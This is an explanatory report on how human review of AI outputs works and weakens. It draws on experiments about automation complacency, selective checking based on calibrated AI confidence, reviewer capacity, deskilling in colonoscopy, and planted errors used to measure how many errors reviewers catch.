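It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Air traffic controllers told the Federal Aviation Administration that its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft gave too many false alerts. But Rein and colleagues pooled 12 studies and found no reliable link between an aid's benefit and either its false-alarm rate or the share of its alerts that were real.

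### A model in which a better machine leads to worse decisions

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models how a better machine can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. A machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a measures the machine's precision. The probability density of the score is a × s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a × (1 − s)^(a−1) for a weak one. When a is 1, the score is pure noise. As a grows, scores move toward 1 for good candidates and toward 0 for weak ones.

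If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can accept the machine's assessment or pay a cost C to find out the truth. A right decision is worth 1, so the recruiter checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the chance of a mistake is too small to justify the cost.

The recruiter is always right when the machine is useless, because they check everyone, and also when it is perfect, even though they check nobody. In between, the recruiter sometimes trusts the machine when it is wrong, so Dell'Acqua describes the accuracy of the final decisions as U-shaped. The next table gives the calculation for a checking cost of 0.2.

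| Machine's own accuracy | Candidates the recruiter checks | Accuracy of final decisions | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 98% | 99.7% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 45% | 95.6% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 20% | 96.8% | 0.93 |
| 99% | 2% | 99.6% | 0.99 |

As the machine becomes more accurate, decisions get worse until its accuracy reaches about 80%, then improve. The recruiter's payoff never falls, because the time saved outweighs the harm to the recruiter from the extra mistakes. As in the other models of effort, the people worse off are those who suffer from the mistakes but don't benefit from the time saved.

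The first half of the U depends on the assumption that checking always gives the right answer, since otherwise a useless machine would not lead to perfect decisions. Dell'Acqua writes that if effort improved accuracy without guaranteeing it, the curve would look more like a J. The model also implies that people who underrate the machine decide better because they check more, but this too assumes that checking is perfect. A person who is often wrong after checking can do harm by distrusting a good machine.

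### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. The job required mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer.

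Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was 75% accurate, 85% accurate or perfect, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, using the AI on eight of them, then judged 32 without feedback. Dell'Acqua analysed only those 32 and excluded 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check.

The figures below add the paper's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI. The score out of 10 gives more credit for right decisions, and less for wrong ones, when recruiters said they were confident.

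| AI's accuracy | Right decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the difference was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On the score that included confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on what the analysis controlled for). Some of that difference may reflect how sure recruiters felt, since the two groups were correct about equally often.

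The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, but there was no reliable increase in the number of sections they opened. More experienced recruiters gained more from the 75% AI than less experienced ones, but less from the other two AIs.

The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught. Recruiters followed the 75% AI about 53% of the time and the 85% AI about 74% of the time. Together with the shares of right decisions, these rates imply that recruiters corrected nearly all of the 75% AI's errors but only about half of the 85% AI's. That would leave uncorrected AI errors in about 1% of applications with the 75% AI and 7% with the 85% AI. But recruiters with the 75% AI also overruled it more often when it was right, in about 23% of all applications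 compared with 18% for the 85% AI, which almost offset the difference.

People who were right only 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught nearly every error, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They still fit Dell'Acqua's claim that recruiters were less alert to the better AI's mistakes, and they show why being less alert doesn't have to make the final decisions much worse.

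In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) concludes from the same results that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. He points out that the 85% AI would have done better without the recruiters, who reduced its accuracy to about 74%. Working alone, it would have matched even the recruiters who received perfect predictions. Recruiters with the 75% AI did about as well as that AI alone.

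Collins also doubts that accuracy explains the differences, because the descriptions of the two AIs differed in other ways. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words might have affected how carefully people worked. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. Collins expects the difference in recruiters' accuracy to disappear if someone repeats the experiment, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to remain.

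Popular accounts have overstated the result. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted by Collins, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In the experiment, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI did slightly better than those with none, though that difference could also be chance.

### Deciding which cases people should check

An alternative to making the AI worse is to have people check only the cases where they are likely to help. Agarwal and colleagues identify these cases for fact-checking in the August 2026 version of their paper. An AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. The probabilities are *calibrated*, so about 70% of statements with x = 0.7 are true. An AI deciding alone would choose the more likely answer and be right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

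V(x) is the probability that a person gives the right answer after seeing x. It reflects everything the person does with that information, such as looking things up, trusting the AI too little or making less effort. The AI should decide alone if max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and a person should decide otherwise.

To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people in July 2024 to each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Participants saw the probability it assigned to each statement, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to the share of right answers at each value of x.

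| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI |

People did better than the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, so you can't tell from the averages that each was better at different statements.

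Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. But this had little effect on the quality of the information they found themselves. The clearest loss was on statements the AI rated as probably false, where that information would have led to the right answer about 3 percentage points less often.

Overconfidence was a bigger problem than failing to give the AI's probability its proper weight. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weighting would add only 0.1.

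In September 2024, the researchers used V to predict the results of five policies for dividing the work, then tested the policies on new participants. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each policy. The last column shows the average time people spent per statement, including the statements the AI decided.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
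| AI decides when confident; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

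Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The best policy was more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and it took less than half their time. It also beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements assigned to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

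The predictions rely on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption was slightly wrong. People who got no AI help did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for them.

Agarwal and colleagues then combined the same estimate of V with the probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, to predict how people would do with a much better AI. With web access, Sol got 86.4% of statements right on its own. If people decided everything with its help, they would be right 83.0% of the time, up from 74.1% with GPT-4o's help on the same statements. But letting people decide everything would now reduce accuracy by more than 3 points compared with using Sol alone.

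The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But people would add only 0.4 points to the AI's own accuracy, down from 2.3, because they and the AI would do about equally well on most of those statements.

Nobody in the experiment used Sol, and people might trust a newer model more or less, which would change V. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at this level of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's answers that the key marked wrong and found that 12 were marked wrong because of incorrect or ambiguous labels. If those 20 are typical, Sol was actually wrong about 5% of the time, and human help might be worth even less than they estimate.

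People can improve on the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. The AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, but people using it generally did better than either alone. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some.

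### Why the two studies disagree

Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may do better with a worse AI, while Agarwal and colleagues found that people did best when they saw all of the AI's information. Their results conflict less than their conclusions. In both experiments, people made less effort when the AI seemed more reliable, but they would often have done better to accept its answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review which found that people rely on AI too little more often than too much. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people with a highly sensitive aid (d′ = 3) combined information less efficiently than pairs of people working together.

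The experiments disagree partly about how much effort falls. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent nearly 40% less time on each application with the 85%-accurate AI than with the 75%-accurate one. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's probabilities reduced the three measures of effort by only 9% to 11% compared with giving them no AI help. The recruiters learned one accuracy figure for the whole tool, which may have encouraged them to hurry through every application. The fact-checkers saw a separate probability for each statement, so they could save their effort for the doubtful ones.

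The two papers also differ on how much effort helps. In Dell'Acqua's model, V(x) is 1 whenever the recruiter checks, so hiding the machine's score would make every decision correct. In the fact-checking data, V(x) was only 0.62 at even odds, where people worked hardest, so losing their effort does less harm.

The shape of V determines whether people should see the AI's exact probability. Suppose the AI gives half of the statements a probability of 0.24 and the other half 0.81. People who see these figures are right 76% of the time. If they saw only the average, about 0.53, they would be right about 63% of the time. Showing the exact probabilities helps here because V is lowest in the middle and curves upward on both sides. If people stopped trying as soon as the AI became fairly confident, V would fall sharply at that point, and a vaguer signal could lead to better decisions.

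A firm can find out which of these applies by showing its reviewers the AI's confidence and recording how often the reviewers are right at each confidence level.

### What selective checking needs

Leaving confident cases to the AI works only if its confidence matches how often it is correct. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 documents and gives 8,000 of them a 99% chance of being correct and the other 2,000 an 80% chance. If it is calibrated, the first group contains 80 errors and the second contains 400. If reviewers read only the second group and catch 80% of its errors, 80 errors remain in each group, 160 in all.

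If the documents in the first group are only 95% likely to be correct, 400 errors in that group go uncorrected instead of 80. The reviewers are as careful as before, but they never see those documents, so the firm can't detect the problem from their corrections. It has to check a random sample of the documents the AI was confident about. In a sample of 300, it should expect about 3 errors if the AI is calibrated and about 15 if only 95% of the documents are correct.

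Besides being calibrated, the AI has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In this example, an AI that gave every document a 95.2% chance of being correct would be calibrated too, but the firm couldn't use those estimates to choose which documents to read.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with 110 participants, who were right about 55% of the time before they saw any advice. Four groups then received advice from AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The groups' final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78%, and was higher when the AI's confidence was more informative. A fifth group's AI was only 55% accurate, yet that group also reached 78%. A less accurate AI can therefore be more useful if people can tell when to believe it, although each group had only 21 to 23 people.

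The rule for choosing between V(x) and max(x, 1 − x) also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that human time is free. A firm would have to compare expected losses and add the cost of checking. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) includes that cost in calculations for AI advice that is about 80%, 70% or 60% accurate. With the 60% advice and free human time, the policies made substantial use of people and did better than the AI alone. The policies used people more selectively as human time became more expensive.

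Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Selective checking reduces this problem because reviewers encounter errors more often. In the example, errors make up 4.8% of all documents but 20% of those that reviewers read.

The method catches fewer errors as the AI improves, though. Suppose a new, calibrated version gives 9,500 documents a 99% chance of being correct and 500 an 80% chance. There are now 195 errors instead of 480, and 115 remain after review instead of 160. But 95 of those 115 are in documents that nobody reads, so better reviewers could prevent at most 20 more errors.

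## How wider use and fading skill change the total risk

The examples of selective checking compared two versions of an AI on the same 10,000 documents. But a firm that buys a better system often gives it more work, including harder work, and its reviewers may gradually lose the skill to check it. Neither change would show up in a test of the old and new systems on a fixed set of cases.

### More outputs and harder cases

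*Flow-by-Flow* illustrates the effect of volume with a review agency. AI helps people write applications, so the agency receives three times as many, while better screening halves its error rate. If the agency used to approve 200 harmful applications out of 10,000, it now approves 300 out of 30,000. Harmful approvals rise by half, even though each application is half as likely to result in one. This assumes that the extra applications are as likely to be harmful as the old ones.

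People may also give a better system harder cases. Suppose a firm's old system drafted 100,000 simple contracts and got 5% wrong. The new one gets only 1% of simple contracts wrong, so the firm also gives it 50,000 complex ones, and it gets 10% of those wrong. The system now makes 6,000 errors instead of 5,000, and errors in complex contracts may cost more.

Whether this makes anyone worse off depends on who handled the complex contracts before. If lawyers drafted them and got 12% wrong, the new system makes 1,000 fewer errors than the lawyers did. If nobody drafted them, all 5,000 errors are new, but the system also adds 45,000 correct contracts.

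Volume can grow quickly once people adopt AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites figures from Google showing that AI wrote about half of the company's new code in late 2025 and about three-quarters in 2026, with engineers approving it. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from better accuracy rather than lower cost or easier access.

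Harm per output is the right measure for a client deciding whether to rely on one document, or for a firm comparing two ways of doing the same amount of work. Total harm matters more to people who are harmed by errors without benefiting from the extra output, and to a regulator that can tolerate only so many accidents. But judging by total harm alone would count against almost any useful service that grows. A clinic that treats three times as many patients with half the error rate harms more people, but it also helps more, and the extra patients might have fared worse without treatment.

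### When reviewer hours are limited

The agency example assumes that reviewers stay as careful when they have three times as much to read. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit on proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the total time reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or rush.

Suppose reviewers search at random, as in the earlier model, and catch 90% of a document's errors in 4.6 minutes. Reviewing 100,000 documents a year then takes about 7,700 hours. If the firm triples its output without adding reviewers, they have about a minute and a half for each document.

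| Documents | Error rate | Minutes per document | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 4.6 | 90% | 500 |
| 300,000 | 2.5% | 4.6 | 90% | 750 |
| 300,000 | 2.5% | 1.5 | 54% | 3,480 |
| 300,000 | 0.36% | 1.5 | 54% | 500 |

Escaped errors rise by half if reviewers check each document with the same care. If total review hours stay the same instead, escaped errors rise almost sevenfold, and the error rate would have to fall by a factor of nearly 14 to bring them back to 500.

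The firm might still gain overall. If each document is worth $20 and each escaped error costs $1,000, the value of the documents minus the losses rises from $1.5 million to about $2.5 million, even with the rushed review. But the losses rise from $0.5 million to $3.5 million, and if clients bear them, the firm has little reason to object.

A firm that bore the losses would hire more reviewers, because when they spend a minute and a half per document, additional review prevents about $5.80 in losses per minute and costs $1 per minute. Fixed review hours are therefore a problem mainly where qualified people are scarce, take years to train, or work for an institution that can't easily expand.

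Hiring may also fail to keep pace with the review load. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays a shortage by only 2.6 years, according to *Flow-by-Flow*, whereas slowing the growth to 15% would nearly double the time before any given amount of spare capacity ran out. This applies to patent offices, courts and journals, where outsiders decide how much to submit. A firm that controls its own output can limit it to what it can check.

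Some evidence suggests that less time leads to weaker review. When a promotion cuts the hours patent examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Capacity can also grow faster in one part of a process than in another. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference introduced a reciprocal reviewing rule. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle.

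### How much practice keeps a skill alive

Even reviewers with enough time can't catch errors they no longer know how to recognise. Singh and colleagues model a worker who is less skilled than the AI and takes over when it fails. The AI fails with probability π. The worker stays actively involved in a share h of the work and leaves the rest to the AI. Skill grows through involvement in failures, at a rate φ × π × h, and fades through leaving work to the AI, at a rate γ × (1 − h). (The model multiplies both by the same factors, which cancel out.) The worker's skill stays constant when the two are equal:

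h = γ / (φ × π + γ)

In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) uses this formula, which he credits to Singh and colleagues, to estimate how much work people in several professions must do to keep their skill. If φ is 1 and γ is 0.05, a worker has to stay involved in 50% of the work when the AI fails 5% of the time, and in 83% when it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they have to stay involved in more of the work to keep the same skill.

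This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. Bauer gives another version of the formula in which people also learn from checking correct outputs. The next table uses that version with the same values of φ and γ. Its columns differ in how much people are assumed to learn from a correct output compared with a failure.

| AI's failure rate | Nothing | A tenth as much | Half as much | Just as much |
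|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 21% | 8% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 26% | 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 83% | 31% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 33% | 9% | 5% |

Bauer points out that the required share rises with reliability unless people learn as much from correct outputs as from failures. But the rise is too small to matter if they learn even half as much from correct outputs. Bauer thinks they learn very little from them, and cites the mammogram experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. That experiment didn't measure what people learned from the images, only how they judged each one.

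The assumption is least plausible for people who do a task without seeing the AI's answer. A radiologist who reads a scan alone gets the same practice whether or not the AI would have read it correctly. Bauer calculates that radiologists need to read over 90% of cases without decisive help from AI to keep their skill. That figure depends on his assumption that they learn only from failures, and on rates of learning and forgetting that he considered plausible but did not measure.

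The formula could also understate the problem. In Singh and colleagues' model, the worker knows when the AI has failed, but a reviewer learns nothing from an error they miss. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and learn only from those, the required share at a 1% failure rate rises from 83% to 93%.

Employers may want to provide less practice just as workers need more. In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave values their skill only when the AI fails, so it involves them less as it expects fewer failures. This can be reasonable. Under the break-even rule, if failures become rare enough, people can handle a smaller share of them without more cases going wrong.

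Gan and Gan find a similar trade-off in a simulation of an organisation whose reviewers use an automated checker. With the weakest checker, reviewers detect 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first breaks down after a long period of normal operation. With the strongest, they detect 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first breaks down, because the organisation no longer pays for routine practice. After ten periods of rebuilding skill, the gap between the two shrinks to about six percentage points. Overall, the organisation still misses fewer errors with the strongest checker (8.8%) than with the weakest (15.0%).

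### Evidence from colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for skill loss at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths in the colon. The centres used the AI in some examinations but not others, depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

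The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the extra workload might have caused the fall. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

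Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, suggest that they might have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

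A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
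|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed reliably from its results before. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. All the doctors also completed the three phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones may have improved with time, which would hide any loss from using AI.

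The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI in other examinations, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, it probably has more to do with attention than with lost skill. The Polish results are more relevant to reviewers who use AI every day, because they will still be using it for other cases when they have to handle one without it.

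Neither study compared a more accurate AI with a less accurate one, so they can't show whether skills fade faster as AI improves. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

### Learning the skill in the first place

People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced reviewers are at risk of losing. Aouad and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new Python library with or without AI. Those with AI were not reliably faster and scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, reading and debugging code. Developers with AI still learned if they asked it about concepts or adapted its suggestions by hand, but not if they handed over the work.

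AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The sample is far too small to settle the question, but a tool that points out what beginners miss could plausibly teach them to see it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that automating junior work could leave too few experts to check AI in future, because people become experts partly by doing routine tasks. The paper bases this warning on a model rather than on measurements, and firms could train people in other ways. But a firm that trains its juniors may lose them to competitors, so each firm has an incentive to let others do the training.

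### Testing whether the skill is still there

Airlines and nuclear plants require recent practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of manual landing skill than total flying experience. But counting hours or landings doesn't measure how much skill remains.

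Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers on new cases with and without the AI, using planted errors if natural ones are too rare. The cases should resemble those that people would face if the AI failed, which may be unfamiliar ones. The test should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

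where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve.

Suppose reviewers raise false alarms on 5% of correct cases. They catch 50% of errors without the AI (d′ = 1.65) and 91% with it (d′ = 2.99). If the reviewers and the AI contribute independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add, with 2.7 from the reviewers and 6.3 from the AI making a total of 9.0. To catch 90% of errors without the AI, the reviewers would have to contribute 8.6, more than three times as much as they do.

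Testing the AI by itself shows whether reviewers use it well. If the AI scores much higher alone than the 6.3 it adds to the reviewers' results, they may be deferring to it instead of combining its evidence with their own. The AI may also rely on the same evidence they do.

A test with 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to detect the shortfall in this example, but not a small loss of skill from one test to the next. To detect a small loss, a firm would need to use more cases, combine results from several reviewers, or wait longer between tests.

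Reviewers also need enough skill to last until new training takes effect. Suppose they lose 10% of their skill each month and training takes four months to work. If they have only just enough skill when the AI fails, they will have 73% of what they need by the fourth monthly decision. To have enough until the training works, they would have to start with 37% more than they need.

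## Planting known errors to measure and sustain checking

A formal test shows how well reviewers check when they know they are being tested, but they may check less carefully in their daily work. The firm's log of corrections can't show this, because it leaves out the errors they miss.

A firm can test its reviewers by adding 100 errors to the work on purpose. Because it knows where these *planted errors* are, it can count the ones reviewers miss as well as the ones they find. Having an expert recheck a random sample of the system's output would be slower, since at an error rate of 1% the expert would have to read about 10,000 documents to find 100 errors.

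### Estimating how many errors escaped

Suppose a firm plants one error in each of 100 documents. Reviewers find 70 of them, along with 35 natural errors, which the system made itself. If reviewers are as good at finding natural errors as planted ones, they found about 70% of the natural errors. The documents therefore contained about 50 natural errors, and reviewers missed about 15.

With only 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 60% to 78%, so the estimated number of escaped errors ranges from about 10 to 23. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this range suggests, because luck also affects how many natural errors the reviewers find. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct limits for this kind of estimate.

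Mills proposed the method in 1972 to estimate how many bugs a program contains. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted bugs are much easier to find than natural ones, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). If so, the method overestimates how many natural errors reviewers catch. If the reviewers in the example found 70% of planted errors but only half of natural ones, there were 70 natural errors instead of 50, and 35 escaped instead of 15.

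Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes that the AI made in the past. These look natural, but the firm knows only about the mistakes that somebody caught, so its collection will contain few of the kind that reviewers usually miss. A new version of the system may also make different mistakes. The estimated catch rate will therefore often be too high, especially for a system whose remaining errors are subtle.

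Changes in the estimated catch rate are more reliable than its level. If a firm plants the same kinds of error before and after an upgrade and reviewers find fewer after it, the reviewers have become less attentive. If they find just as many, any fall in the true catch rate must be because the system's own errors have become harder to recognise.

### Comparing two reviewers

A firm can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same documents separately. Biologists count animals in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next day's catch have marks. Let n₁ be the number of errors the first reviewer finds and n₂ the number the second finds. Here m is the number that both find, not the miss rate. The estimated total is

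N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 28, including 21 of the first reviewer's 30. The second reviewer therefore found 70% of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer also found 70% of all errors, there were 40 in total. The two reviewers found 37 different errors between them, so about three remain.

This estimate is too low if both reviewers find the same easy errors. The next table shows average results for documents with 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones. A reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 20% chance of finding each hard one.

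| Kind of error | Total | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 42.5 | 67.5 |

The formula gives 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71 errors. The reviewers would conclude that about four remain, when more than 30 do. Their lists overlap so much because both consist mostly of easy errors, and the overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error and so find few of the same ones.

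Briand and colleagues tried several versions of the method on specification documents that professionals at NASA had reviewed. Each document had 15 to 29 known errors, so the researchers could compare the estimates with those counts. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four reviewers no version was accurate enough. The researchers recommend a version that allows for some errors being harder to find than others. Few firms can have four people read every document, but they could do it for a small sample.

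### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted fictional threats in X-ray images of passengers' baggage for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce Threat Image Projection (TIP). The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the software reveals that the threat was fictional. The screener then has to inspect the bag again without the inserted image, in case it also contains a real threat. The software also records each fictional threat that the screener misses.

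Threat image projection usually adds fictional threats to 1–4% of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million of these threats. Scores based on about 100 threats per screener had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. At the airport's target rate of 2.9%, a screener would have to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 threats.

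A reliability of 0.7 is enough to divide screeners roughly into stronger and weaker. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.9 would take almost 400 threats per screener, according to the standard formula they used. A firm can therefore learn how well its reviewers do as a group long before it can fairly judge any one of them.

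TIP scores also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This suggests the scores measure something useful, though an earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Some fictional threats look artificial. In about one image in six, the threat lies at an odd angle to everything around it, which makes it easier to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport where screeners missed 11.7% of fictional threats. They estimated that the miss rate would have been 12.8% if none had been misaligned.

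How full the bags were mattered more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of nearly empty bags and trays, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Someone smuggling a bomb would probably choose a full bag, so a score based on all bags overstates how well screeners would do against a real attacker. A firm that plants its errors in short, simple documents would likewise overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

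### Whether planted errors help people find real ones

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so adding some could help them find the rest. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student did 250 searches with a T in 10% of them, and another 250 with 50 extra searches added. For about half of the students, the extra searches all contained a T and were scattered among the others. For the rest, the extra searches came together in the middle, and half of them contained a T. After each extra search, the researchers told the students whether there had been a T and showed them where it was.

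Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts when they also did the extra searches, and neither raised reliably more false alarms. Scattering the planted targets worked about as well as grouping them, and has the advantage of showing how a person's performance changes over the day.

The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted more often, but did not look at more shapes in total. This may explain why they found more of only one letter. Planting only wrong figures may therefore not help a firm's reviewers notice missing clauses.

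In a fourth experiment, some students got no feedback on the planted targets. Planting still helped, which suggests that it works mainly by making targets seem more common. Across all students, planting raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%. Students who got feedback did better overall, but their lead was not reliably larger when targets were planted, so feedback may not be the reason for their lead.

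Letters on a screen are much simpler than bags or documents, but Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that hadn't.

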